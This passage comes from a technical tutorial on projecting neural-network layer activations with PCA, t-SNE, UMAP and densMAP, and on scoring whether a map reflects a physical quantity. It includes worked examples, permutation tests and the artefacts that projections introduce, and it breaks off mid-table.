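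Many physical quantities vary continuously, and other methods can show this better than t-SNE and UMAP. de Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from primate brain tissue grown in the laboratory for up to 120 days. The cells formed a continuous developmental sequence, but UMAP and especially t-SNE broke it into clusters. Laplacian eigenmaps, which computes coordinates from the eigenvectors of a neighbour graph, recovered the sequence along its first axis. For an overlay of temperature or energy, it makes sense to start with PCA and try Laplacian eigenmaps if the first few components explain little of the variance. A layer may have a gradient even if t-SNE doesn't show one.

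### Starting positions and a first pass of PCA

PCA gives the same map every time, except that an axis may come out mirrored. In t-SNE and UMAP, the map depends on where the points start. Kobak and Berens found that when t-SNE starts from random positions, the placement of separate clusters depends mostly on the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They recommend starting from the first two principal components, scaled to a suitable size. This makes the map reproducible, and in their tests it improved the broad layout without losing any local detail.

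UMAP normally takes its starting positions from eigenvectors of its neighbour graph, but its random sampling still makes each run slightly different. McInnes and colleagues measured how much UMAP and t-SNE maps changed when they mapped only part of a dataset of one million cells. The UMAP map of 5 per cent of the cells was closer to the full UMAP map than any t-SNE map of a subsample was to the full t-SNE map. UMAP's more informative starting positions may explain part of this advantage.

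Fixing the seed makes a map repeatable, but its features may still be accidents of that seed, so it is better to run several seeds and trust only the features that recur. van der Maaten and Hinton think it fairly harmless to make several maps and keep the best one, because the aim is to see the structure of the data at hand. That is reasonable if the map is chosen for having the lowest value of the objective, but not if it is chosen because q looks most orderly on it.

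Researchers often use PCA to reduce the activations to about 50 dimensions before running t-SNE or UMAP. This speeds up the calculation and removes small variations, many of which are noise. But unless the researcher standardises the activations first, PCA will probably also remove a quantity with very little variance, such as the speed stored as v/1000 in the earlier example, and no t-SNE setting can recover it. McInnes and colleagues found that PCA destroyed much of the structure in 7,200 photographs of rotating objects, which UMAP could process directly with all 49,152 numbers per photograph. A researcher who uses PCA first should report how much variance it kept and make at least one map with more PCA components.

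### Preserving density with densMAP

If a layer's activation vectors hardly change between 1 and 3 metres per second but spread out widely between 5 and 7, ordinary UMAP may give both ranges similar areas on the map. densMAP reduces this distortion. For each input, it calculates one local radius in the layer and another on the map, each a weighted average of the squared distances to the input's neighbours. It then adds a term to UMAP's objective that rewards a high correlation between the logarithms of the two radii. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) explain both UMAP and densMAP in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*.

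*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows that density can also be distorted in real data. In its atlas of 86,024 cells from a developing worm, nonlinear maps make some cell types look sparser or denser than they should. *Sex- and age-specific development of ssRNA virus receptor expression* describes the use of den-SNE, a similar modification of t-SNE, on gene activity in the human brain, with several random seeds to check that the map was stable.

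Benitez-Walz, Mes and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive learning of extragalactic stellar streams*, trained a network without labels on images of 38,334 galaxies, then used UMAP and densMAP to map the 512 numbers it produced for each galaxy. They coloured the maps by the share of volunteers who had seen signs of a major merger. They used UMAP only to look for regions of similar galaxies, and densMAP to measure how strongly the merger votes were clustered, because a cluster's apparent strength depends on density. Choosing densMAP was sensible, but they measured clustering by the mutual information between the map's two axes, which would change if the map were rotated, even though the distances between galaxies would stay the same.

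### Lining up the maps of successive layers

Two layers may arrange the inputs in nearly the same way but produce maps that are rotated, mirrored or differently scaled. To make the maps comparable, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) used the same 9,984 test images for every layer and aligned the maps in two stages.

First, they made a UMAP map of the raw images, with min_dist set to 0.8 to spread the points out, and used its coordinates as the starting positions for every layer. Then they fitted each layer's finished map to that of the previous layer with a Procrustes transformation. If xᵢ is an image's position on the previous map and yᵢ its position on the new one, this method finds the scale s, the rotation or reflection R and the shift t that minimise

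Σ ‖xᵢ − (sRyᵢ + t)‖²

The transformation moves and resizes the map without changing its shape, so every point keeps the same neighbours. In a network trained to recognise handwritten Japanese characters, the aligned maps showed most of the ten classes becoming more distinct with depth, though two classes were still split into several pieces at the output.

If every map starts from the same positions, the layout of the raw images may carry over into all of them and make the layers look more alike than they are. One check is to start each map from that layer's own principal components and apply only the Procrustes step. PCA maps also need this step, because the sign of each axis is arbitrary. The Procrustes fit rescales each map, so the overall size of the cloud of points is not comparable between layers.

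### Networks that need no projection

Some networks have a middle layer with only a handful of activations, which a researcher can plot directly against q. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) built such a network, called SciNet, in *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks*. Its encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers. Its decoder receives only those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a later time, and outputs an answer. All the information the decoder needs about the system must therefore pass through the small layer.

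For a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency and the damping in two separate activations and left the spare ones at zero. In tests with layers of different sizes, the error in predicting measurements on a quantum bit fell until the layer had two activations. For a pair of quantum bits, it fell until the layer had six. Describing these systems in quantum theory also requires two and six real parameters, respectively.

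In their best-known example, Iten and colleagues gave SciNet the angles of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth, simulated weekly over Copernicus's lifetime, and had it predict later angles. They plotted each of its two middle-layer activations as a height above a plane whose axes were the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Both plots were flat, tilted surfaces, so each activation was a weighted sum of the two Sun-centred angles. A plot against Earth's angle alone would have shown only a wide band of points.

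The network's design strongly favoured this result. Iten and colleagues allowed the middle activations to change from week to week only by a constant amount. They also simulated circular orbits, so the Sun-centred angles advanced by the same amount every week, while the angles seen from Earth did not. The pendulum result depended instead on a training method that favours activations that vary independently of one another. Iten and colleagues note that separating physical parameters that are correlated in the training data would need further development.

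In *Minuet*, Gagliano, Shen and Villar (2025) trained a network on real images of about six million galaxies, each 72 by 72 pixels in three colour filters. The network learned to compress each image into five numbers and reconstruct the image from them, without using any physical labels. The team plotted all ten pairs of these numbers directly, without UMAP, and coloured the scatter plots by redshift, stellar mass and rate of star formation. Redshift was strongly correlated with all five numbers, while mass and star formation varied mainly with the fifth. The fourth number split the galaxies into two clusters, one of which contained the lowest redshifts.

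A second model, trained to predict the physical properties from the five numbers, explained 78 per cent of the variance in stellar mass and 75 per cent in redshift for galaxies it had not been trained on. The same kind of model explained 76 per cent of the variance in mass when it used 768 numbers per galaxy from AION-1, a much larger astronomy network. This is good evidence that five numbers are enough to recover most of the available information about mass. However, most of the catalogue's values came from fitting models to the galaxies' brightness in different filters. The network and the catalogue therefore relied on much the same light, so some of the agreement may reflect shared errors.

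The small layer also loses information. Minuet's reconstructions do not preserve the direction in which a galaxy is tilted, and its five numbers describe irregular shapes poorly. A classifier for galaxy mergers scored 0.23 with Minuet's numbers and 0.41 with AION-1's, on a scale where guessing scores 0.08 and perfection scores 1. A larger layer might have kept a quantity that is missing from such a plot. Researchers also have to build in the small layer before training, so they still need a projection to map an existing network with hundreds of activations per layer.

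## Turning the coloured picture into a measurement

People can disagree about whether a coloured map looks orderly, and the map may misrepresent the layer. A researcher can avoid both problems by calculating a score for that order from the full activation vectors, then repeating the calculation on the map's coordinates. The first score describes the layer, and the difference between the two shows how much order the projection added or removed.

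That difference can be large. In *Self-supervised Synthetic Pretraining for Inference of Stellar Mass Embedded in Dense Gas* (2025), Hirashima, Nozaki and Harada estimated the masses of young stars from simulated maps of the gas around them. They trained their network only on synthetic fractal images, then used it to turn each gas map into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A PCA map of these vectors, coloured by stellar mass, showed only a "weak trend". But predictions of the logarithm of each star's mass from its five nearest neighbours in the full space explained 80 per cent of the variance.

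The 80 per cent may be too high. The team had 32,000 snapshots of growing stars but do not say whether they kept all the snapshots of each star in the same part of the data. If they did not, a snapshot's nearest neighbour may be the same star a moment earlier.

### Four scores for a layer

The k-nearest-neighbour score suits a continuous quantity. For each input i, find the k inputs with the closest activation vectors, leaving out i itself, and average their values of q to get a prediction q̂ᵢ. Then compare the errors with the total spread of q around its mean q̄:

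score = 1 − Σ(qᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting the mean for every input scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. For an angle, the prediction comes from averaging the sines and cosines of the neighbours' angles rather than the angles themselves.

A layer may be orderly in one region and disordered in another, which a single score hides. *Lyman Break Galaxy selection and redshift measurement with supervised contrastive learning* (2026) describes a local check: if a galaxy's nearest neighbours have widely scattered redshifts, its own predicted redshift is less reliable. (Training had explicitly pushed galaxies with similar redshifts together, so good predictions overall are no surprise there.)

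For classes, such as metals and insulators, the corresponding score is the neighbourhood hit. This is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that belong to its own class, averaged over all inputs. Rauber and colleagues calculated it on their maps with k = 6. The score expected by chance depends on the class sizes. If 90 per cent of the inputs are metals and the rest are insulators, random neighbours would give about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

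The silhouette score asks more of the classes, because it is high only when they form compact groups with gaps between them. For input i, let a be the mean distance to the other members of its class and b the mean distance to the members of the nearest other class. Then

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and researchers usually average it over all inputs. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) warns that unequal class sizes can distort this average, so an average within each class is also useful. The score can also mislead when the points form rings. In an example from *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), 600 points lay in three concentric rings, but the division with the best silhouette had 15 pieces. The silhouette is also a poor choice for a continuous quantity cut into classes such as slow, medium and fast, because neighbouring classes have no gap between them.

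Finally, the rank correlation tests whether inputs that are farther apart in the layer also differ more in q. Every pair of inputs is ranked by distance d(i,j) and again by |qᵢ − qⱼ|, and Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied pairs share the average of their ranks. Handling ties differently can change the result. In one comparison in *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026), breaking ties by listing order would have raised a correlation from 0.756 to 0.771.

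*Rank-N-Contrast* (2022) computed this kind of correlation for 2,000 inputs to a network. Similarity between activation vectors correlated strongly with similarity between temperatures (ρ = 0.822), but the network had been trained to predict temperature.

The rank correlation gives weight to distant pairs, which the nearest-neighbour score ignores. If a layer arranges its inputs by energy along a horseshoe, the inputs with the lowest and highest energies lie close together at the two tips. This lowers the rank correlation, even though most inputs still have neighbours of similar energy.

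### A worked example with six clips

Suppose a layer has one activation, and six clips of a rolling ball have these values:

| Clip | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Speed after shuffling | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of A are B and C, so its predicted speed is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. The six predictions are 2.5, 2, 1.5, 6.5, 6 and 5.5, and their squared errors add up to 9. The mean speed is 4, and the squared deviations from it add up to 28. The score is 1 − 9/28 ≈ 0.68. The clips lie in perfect order of speed, but the score is below 1 because A, C, D and F each have two neighbours that are both slower or both faster than the clip itself.

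After shuffling, the predictions are 4, 6, 3, 4.5, 2.5 and 4. The squared errors add up to 61.5, and the score drops to 1 − 61.5/28 = −1.20. If we call speeds below 4 metres per second slow and the rest fast, we can calculate the other scores too:

| Score | True speeds | Shuffled speeds |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest-neighbour score, k = 2 | 0.68 | −1.20 |
| Neighbourhood hit, k = 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
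| Silhouette | 0.70 | −0.16 |
| Rank correlation | 0.99 | −0.33 |

### The permutation test

One shuffle might score unusually low, so a permutation test uses many. The researcher keeps the activation vectors fixed, shuffles the values of q among them, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 9,999 times. If b of the B shuffles score at least as high as the real data, then p = (b + 1)/(B + 1). A small p means that such a high score would rarely arise if q were unrelated to the arrangement.

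Six clips can be ordered in only 720 ways, so we can check them all. In 72 of these orders, the nearest-neighbour score is at least 0.68, which gives p = 0.10. The score depends only on which three speeds are assigned to A, B and C, so no arrangement of these speeds could give a lower p. The rank correlation uses all 15 distances, and only the true order and its exact reverse reach 0.99, which gives p = 2/720, or about 0.003.

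The shuffles also give the nearest-neighbour score expected by chance, which is −0.80, the average over all 720 orders. With many inputs, this average is close to −1/k, because the mean of k random values is a noisier guess than the overall mean. A score of 0 with k = 5 is therefore better than chance.

For the rank correlation, the researcher must shuffle the six speeds, not the 15 differences between them. Each clip appears in five pairs, so the differences are not independent. The p-value from standard software is calculated as if the 15 pairs were independent, so it is usually too small.

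Repeated measurements of the same object can also be misleading. Suppose a laboratory photographs six metal samples 100 times each, and each sample has its own temperature. The network distinguishes the samples only by their scratches, which have nothing to do with temperature. All the photographs of one sample lie together in the layer, so each photograph's neighbours have the same temperature as it does, and the nearest-neighbour score is 1. If the researcher shuffles the 600 temperatures individually, the score falls sharply and p is tiny, which wrongly suggests that the layer is organised by temperature.

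The correct shuffle gives all 100 photographs of a sample the same new temperature. Every shuffle then also scores 1, so p = 1 and the apparent evidence disappears. The neighbour search should also skip other photographs of the same sample, or the score will still be misleading. More photographs don't help, because six samples still allow only 720 orders. If q changes over time, as the mass of a growing star does, the researcher can swap whole histories between objects.

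A researcher who tried many layers and settings has to include that search in the test. For each shuffle, they recalculate the score for every layer and setting and keep the highest. They then compare the best score from the unshuffled data with these maxima. Even then, a small p-value shows only that q and the arrangement are related. Showing that training created the relationship also requires an untrained network as a control.

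### Scoring the map

Once the layer has a score, the same formulas work on the map's coordinates. If the map scores much lower than the layer, the projection has lost some of the order. If it scores higher, the projection may have exaggerated it. Two further scores measure how faithful the map is to the layer, without using q at all. Roy (2021), in *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction*, gives the formula for the first:

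trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

Here n is the number of inputs, and j runs over the false neighbours of i, which are among its k nearest points on the map but not in the layer. r(i,j) is the rank of j by distance from i in the layer, with 1 for the nearest. A false neighbour that is far away in the layer therefore lowers the score more than one ranked just outside the k nearest. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, which are among the k nearest in the layer but not on the map, and takes the ranks from the map. The factor in front keeps both scores between 0 and 1 as long as k is less than half of n.

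Suppose a one-dimensional map of the six clips places every clip correctly except F, which lands at −1.5, just beyond A. With k = 2, F becomes a false neighbour of A. F was the fifth nearest to A in the layer, so the penalty is 5 − 2 = 3. The penalties for all the clips add up to 10, so trustworthiness is 1 − 10/30 = 0.67. Continuity is 0.60. Misplacing that one clip lowers the nearest-neighbour score for speed from 0.68 in the layer to −0.75 on the map, even though the layer is well organised by speed.

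A trustworthy map may still show no trace of q. If the layer's activations don't depend on speed, for example, a trustworthy map should show the speeds thoroughly mixed.

### When the labels do not match the clusters

A layer can get a low separation score even when it distinguishes the classes. For example, if four inputs of class X lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and two of class Y lie at 5 and 6, every input's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class, so the neighbourhood hit with k = 1 is perfect. But the average silhouette is only 0.08, because class X forms two groups, one on either side of Y. The house numbers that Rauber and colleagues mapped also had more than one cluster per class.

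Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, also describe the opposite case, in which several classes share one cluster. People choose labels for their own reasons, so the data won't necessarily have a gap where two labels meet. When two classes do overlap, a map that artificially separates them gets a better silhouette score than one that shows the overlap accurately.

They measure the separation of every pair of classes twice, once in the original space and once on the map, with a score that runs from 0 to 1. Label-Trustworthiness is 1 minus the average loss of separation on the map, and Label-Continuity is 1 minus the average gain. If metals and insulators are the only classes, and their separation scores 0.3 in the layer and 0.7 on the map, Label-Trustworthiness is 1, but Label-Continuity is 0.6 because the map exaggerates the separation.

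One can also check the labels before drawing a map. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) examines the weighted neighbour links that t-SNE and UMAP build first. It defines precision as the share of an input's link weight that goes to its own class, and recall as a measure of how well the members of a class are connected to one another. Low precision with small neighbourhoods means that the classes are mixed in the data. High precision with low recall means that each class is separate from the others but split into several groups.

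They tried this on 19,029 nerve fibres from brain scans, which belong to eight known bundles. At the usual t-SNE perplexity of 30, most bundles broke into several clusters. They used precision and recall to choose a perplexity of 606, which suited the bundles much better overall. One bundle needed a perplexity of at least 1,331 to form a single cluster, but by then some of the others had begun to merge, so no single map could show all eight bundles as separate, compact clusters.

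Individual mismatches are also ambiguous. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out that when an input's label differs from that of most of its neighbours, the label may be wrong, the neighbours may be misleading, or both labels may be reasonable. Someone has to look at the input to find out which explanation applies.

### How plotting choices create or hide a gradient

The scores do not depend on colour, so they also guard against problems with how the map is drawn. A common problem is the rainbow colour scale, whose yellow and light-blue bands stand out and can make a steadily rising quantity seem to have boundaries. A scale that runs steadily from dark to light avoids this.

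The limits of the colour scale matter just as much. Suppose a set of samples runs smoothly from 300 to 310 kelvin. If the scale runs only from 304 to 306, every sample below 304 gets the darkest colour and every sample above 306 gets the lightest, so the smooth slope looks like two phases with a sharp border. If the set also includes one faulty reading of 1,000 kelvin and the software stretches the scale to fit it, the other samples occupy the lowest 1.4 per cent of the scale and all look the same. A histogram of q beside the colour bar, with the limits marked, lets readers spot both problems.

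On crowded maps, points cover one another. A dot 1 millimetre across has an area of about 0.8 square millimetres, so 100,000 of them would cover a map 10 centimetres square nearly eight times over. Readers see only the points drawn last. Plotting software usually draws points in the order of the table, so if the table is sorted by q, the highest values end up on top.

This can produce a colour gradient even when speed is unrelated to position. If each of the seven speeds is equally common everywhere on the map, the top point where ten overlap has an average speed of 6.75 metres per second, because it is the fastest of the ten. Points that lie alone have an average speed of 4 metres per second. The map therefore fades from a bright, dense centre to a darker, sparse edge.

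Drawing the points in random order removes this effect, and smaller points also help. Transparent points are less reliable, because overlapping colours blend into new ones that may not be on the scale. For very large sets, dividing the map into small cells and colouring each by its median q works better. A second picture should show the spread of q within each cell, because a cell that mixes very high and very low values can otherwise look the same as one full of middling values.

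### Matching components with nuclear theory

Some researchers have compared the structure of a layer with formulas from physics. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from two inputs, the number of protons Z and the number of neutrons N. The most important property was the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. A formula from 1935 approximates it, with A = Z + N:

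E = a_V·A − a_S·A^(2/3) − a_C·Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A·(N − Z)²/A + δ

The first term grows with the volume of the nucleus. The next three correct for its surface, the repulsion between protons, and unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term δ depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

The team applied PCA to the last hidden layer. Each principal component gives one number per nucleus, and so does each term of the formula, so the team could compare components with terms by cosine similarity. The leading component resembled the volume term, and a much smaller one resembled the pairing term. Another had a staircase pattern that the 1935 formula lacks but that resembled a later correction from the nuclear shell model, in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable.

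The volume match is weak evidence because volume dominates the binding energy, which was a target, so any accurate network would probably have a large component resembling the volume term. The staircase is more interesting, because an accurate network has to include shell effects in its total but need not isolate them in one component. Kitouni and colleagues show the matches as pictures, without the similarity values or the values expected by chance. With many components and about a dozen candidate terms, some pairs will look alike by chance. A permutation test that kept the best match from each shuffle would have addressed this, as long as the shuffled terms stayed as smooth as the real ones.

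They did put numbers on the network's first step, which assigns a vector to each value of Z and N. One score was the fraction of consecutive numbers that lay in the right order along the first principal component. Another compared the average distance between even and odd numbers with the average distance within each group:

R = 2·d(even, odd) / [d(even, even) + d(odd, odd)]

If parity makes no difference, R is about 1. Both scores were related to the error on held-out nuclei, whereas error on the training nuclei did not correlate with order. But the models also trained on different amounts of data, from 10 to 90 per cent of the nuclei. More data could have improved both the order and the predictions, so the order may not have caused the better predictions.

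The team also used two components of the last hidden layer to derive a new formula for the binding energy. Its typical error was about 4,600 kiloelectronvolts, compared with 8,000 for the 1935 formula. The components therefore contain information about binding energy, though the new formula is harder to interpret.

### Counting the dimensions of a field theory

Theory sometimes predicts how many independent quantities a set of points should vary with. Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Physics*, tested such a prediction in lattice field theory, which simulates quantum fields on a grid. The behaviour of their simple field depends on two numbers, called couplings. For each of 361 pairs of couplings, they prepared a network that generates random samples of the field. They treated the 19,689 weights of each network as one data point, so each point on their maps represents a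 whole network instead of an input.

Their method, JEPAWG, compresses each set of weights to 16 numbers. If those numbers reflect only the two couplings, the points should lie on a two-dimensional sheet, possibly a curved one, within the 16-dimensional space. To count the dimensions, the team looked at how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the radius around a point captures about twice as many neighbours on a line and four times as many on a sheet. If Rⱼ is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

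dimension = [ (1/(K − 1)) · Σ log(R_K / Rⱼ) ]⁻¹

The sum runs from j = 1 to K − 1, with K = 10, and the team averaged the result over all points.

| Method | Sees the couplings in training | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| True number of couplings | | 2 |
| JEPAWG | Yes | 2.01 |
| PCA | No | 2.34 |
| Autoencoder | No | 3.68 |
| Variational autoencoder | No | 4.88 |

The autoencoders kept information unrelated to the couplings. The 361 networks came from two separate training runs, and the autoencoder's map split into two clusters, one for each run. JEPAWG placed both runs on a single smooth sheet.

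The comparison favours JEPAWG, because its training rewards it for matching the couplings. PCA came fairly close to 2 without such a reward. The team reduced every representation to its top five principal components before estimating the dimension, so the variational autoencoder's estimate of 4.88 is almost as high as it could be, and the true figure may be larger. They also discarded training runs in which JEPAWG collapsed to roughly one coupling direction. Including those runs would presumably have lowered its average.

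Göbel and colleagues coloured the JEPAWG map by the Binder cumulant, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases of the field, and found a smooth gradient. JEPAWG never received this quantity in training, but the couplings determine it, so a map organised by the couplings would show the gradient anyway.

Their shuffling test is more informative. Because JEPAWG uses the couplings in training, shuffling them afterwards would not reveal whether it had memorised the pairs. The team therefore shuffled the couplings first and retrained. The retrained versions fitted the false pairs as well as the original had fitted the true ones, with an R² of about 0.97. On the true pairs, however, a linear formula recovered the couplings from the retrained versions with an R² of only about 0.1, compared with 0.99 from the original. When the team swapped couplings only between near neighbours, the R² stayed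 above 0.9. JEPAWG therefore needs a real correspondence between couplings and weights to recover the couplings.

Some of that correspondence was built in, since all 361 networks descended from two parent networks that took the couplings as an input. This isn't true of the weights that control the field's overall average. The parents used the same values of these weights for every pair of couplings, so any variation must come from the later training at each pair. The team measured how fast the weights changed as the couplings changed. For the weights that control the average, this rate had a correlation of 0.67 with the field's susceptibility, which peaks at the transition between phases. For the weights that act mostly locally, the correlation was slightly negative.

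## Errors that the projection itself introduces

A map can show clusters, gaps or curves that the activation vectors do not have, and it can hide real structure. Trustworthiness and continuity scores detect some of these errors by comparing each point's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the layer. They miss others, because a map can preserve every point's neighbours and still misrepresent how far apart the groups are.

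### How t-SNE widens gaps

t-SNE uses the squared distances between activation vectors only to calculate the probabilities p(j|i). Adding the same constant C to every squared distance gives

p(j|i) = exp(−(d(i,j)² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(d(i,k)² + C) / 2σᵢ²)

Each exponential becomes its original value times exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities are therefore unchanged for any width σᵢ, and the search for the chosen perplexity ends at the same widths. t-SNE places the points using only these probabilities, so the map does not change either.

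If the squared distances are 1 within each of two groups and 100 between them, points in different groups are ten times as far apart as points in the same group, and the silhouette score is 0.9. Adding C = 10,000 to every squared distance changes these values to 10,001 and 10,100. The ratio of the distances falls to √(10,100/10,001), or about 1.005, and the silhouette score falls to 0.005. t-SNE produces the same two clusters in both cases.

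Every squared distance between inputs can be increased by the same amount C by adding one extra activation per input, equal to √(C/2) for that input and 0 for all the others. The squared distance between any two inputs then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. Bergam and colleagues used the fact that this increase doesn't affect t-SNE to prove that any clustered dataset has "impostors", which have arbitrarily weak clusters but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

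The impostor dataset has the same t-SNE map as the original data and keeps the distances between inputs in the same order. Each input therefore has the same nearest neighbours, and the nearest-neighbour score, neighbourhood hit and rank correlation don't change. Only the silhouette score drops. A t-SNE map can support the claim that neighbouring inputs have similar values of the physical quantity q, but not that the layer divides its inputs into widely separated groups.

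This insensitivity can also be useful. Noise spread over many activations adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which has little effect on a t-SNE map. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more similar as the dimension rose, but the map still showed two clusters. The clusters were real, but the gap between them on the map was a poor measure of how far apart the clouds were.

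Running PCA first breaks the exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from data with very different degrees of clustering. UMAP behaves similarly. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before calculating its weights, so a constant added to the distances rather than their squares cancels exactly. On the blood-cell impostor, UMAP kept the clusters but changed their positions.

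### Clusters from almost nothing

If all the distances in a dataset are nearly equal, tiny differences between them determine the whole map. Bergam and colleagues proved that every map t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can also come from data whose distances are arbitrarily close to equal. In their demonstration with 200 equidistant points, changing the squared distances by about 1 per cent produced strikingly different maps, and UMAP was just as unstable. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so it is worth plotting a histogram of them before making a map.

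UMAP can also show clusters in small samples of data that has none. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, drew 100 random points from a single elongated cloud in three dimensions. UMAP split the cloud into pieces, and the map changed with each new sample. UMAP's developers advise care with fewer than 500 inputs, but many scientific datasets are as small as this one.

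Irizarry's second example more closely resembles a test for a continuous physical quantity. He mapped the genotypes of African Americans and Puerto Ricans together with those of British, Spanish and Yoruba people. UMAP put most of the African Americans in one cluster and most of the Puerto Ricans in another. PCA spread both groups between the European and West African samples with no clear break, which fits their known history of mixed ancestry. UMAP could also split the activations of a layer that varies smoothly with temperature into separate clusters, and a researcher might then report that the network had learned to distinguish two phases.

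### Outliers and central points

In t-SNE, the probabilities p(j|i) for each input i add up to 1, however far that input lies from the rest. The software widens the bell curve around the input until it covers enough neighbours, so even an extreme outlier is strongly attracted to some other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the gap between one point and the rest of a finished map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that diameter.

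In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, whereas t-SNE mixed them in with the others. UMAP also hides outliers and tends to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE leaves them at the edges. A map could hide a faulty detector reading or a rare state of matter in the same way. To find such inputs, the researcher can colour the map by each input's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, measured in the full layer.

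A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map more than one far away. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds clearly. When they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map barely changed.

Suppose each of the 2,000 coordinates has a variance of 1 within a cloud. The squared distance between two points from the same cloud is then about 2 per coordinate, or 4,000 in total, while the squared distance from either point to the centre of the cloud is only about 2,000. As long as the clouds are not too far apart, the overall mean is therefore the nearest neighbour of most points, and it takes much of the probability that would otherwise hold each cluster together.

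Adding points near the centre of the data can also distort a map of a language model's activation vectors. Bergam and colleagues took vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and added 220 artificial points, each an average of several vectors. This roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE map, whereas adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower it. A single central point had less effect in UMAP, but several could distort the clusters considerably.

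An input that is a nearest neighbour of very many others can distort the map. A researcher can find such inputs by counting how often each one appears among the nearest neighbours of the others. In a set of video clips, for example, a blank clip might be a neighbour of hundreds of others. If so, the researcher should remake the map without it.

### Structure that disappears

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may be unrelated to q. Suppose a layer's activations vary in three independent directions with variances of 100, 25 and 1, and only the third carries q. A two-component PCA map keeps 125/126, or 99.2 per cent, of the variance but drops the third direction, so points coloured by q show no pattern. The layer still contains q, and a linear function of its activations can recover it exactly.

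The share of variance on the axes does not reveal the problem here. A better check is to calculate the correlation between q and each component, which here is 0, 0 and 1. The nearest-neighbour score in the full layer may also help, but if the layer had dozens of high-variance directions instead of two, that score would fall to near chance and only a fitted formula would find q.

t-SNE can miss even large clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, collected five datasets, including radar profiles of forests, a million biological cells and 11 million simulated particle collisions. When they sorted each table of similarities by cluster, it showed clear blocks, meaning that most links ran between members of the same cluster. The t-SNE maps showed only a diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a tangle.

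On the three smallest datasets, two better optimisation algorithms usually reached a lower value of t-SNE's objective without revealing the main clusters. A different mapping method showed the clusters clearly despite scoring worse on that objective. Choosing the run with the lowest objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the map shows the main clusters.

Yang and colleagues also varied the perplexity from 10 to 150, without success. For large datasets, Kobak and Berens recommend a perplexity of 1 per cent of the sample size, which would be 580 for even the smallest of the three datasets. Yang and colleagues report that perplexities above 500 merge the clusters into one, but combining small and large values might have worked better.

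Proofs that t-SNE displays clusters correctly assume that the clusters are compact and well separated. Yang and colleagues checked these assumptions on several datasets and found violations in every dataset. In a standard example with two interlocking crescents, 92 per cent of the pairs of points within a cluster were less similar than one of the proofs requires. Inputs that vary continuously with a physical quantity often form long, curved groups like these crescents.

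Some errors arise because two dimensions offer too little room. Suppose one input is a neighbour of many others that are not neighbours of one another. An accurate map must place these others within some distance r of the central point but more than r from each other. At most five points can meet this condition in a plane, and at most 12 in three dimensions.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, generalised this argument. They treated the data as a graph, with a link between each pair of neighbours, and asked how many dimensions a map needs to keep linked points close and unlinked points apart. For almost all graphs, the required dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of points. For almost all graphs in which every point has the same small number of links, it grows nearly as fast. The limit remains even when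 the data has clear clusters.

These results still allow an accurate map of a particular layer. With the constants filled in, their general bound rules out a flat map of a typical graph only above about a million points, and a typical graph has far more links than a nearest-neighbour graph. Simple chains and loops also fit easily in two dimensions, so if a single quantity places the inputs along a line, a flat map can keep all their neighbours.

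### Arcs and rings from smooth data

PCA often bends a simple sequence into an arc. Suppose a layer has six units, and each switches from 0 to 1 when a ball's speed passes a different threshold. At 1 metre per second all six are off, at 2 the first is on, and at 7 they are all on. PCA turns these seven activation vectors into the following coordinates:

| Speed (m/s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
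|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
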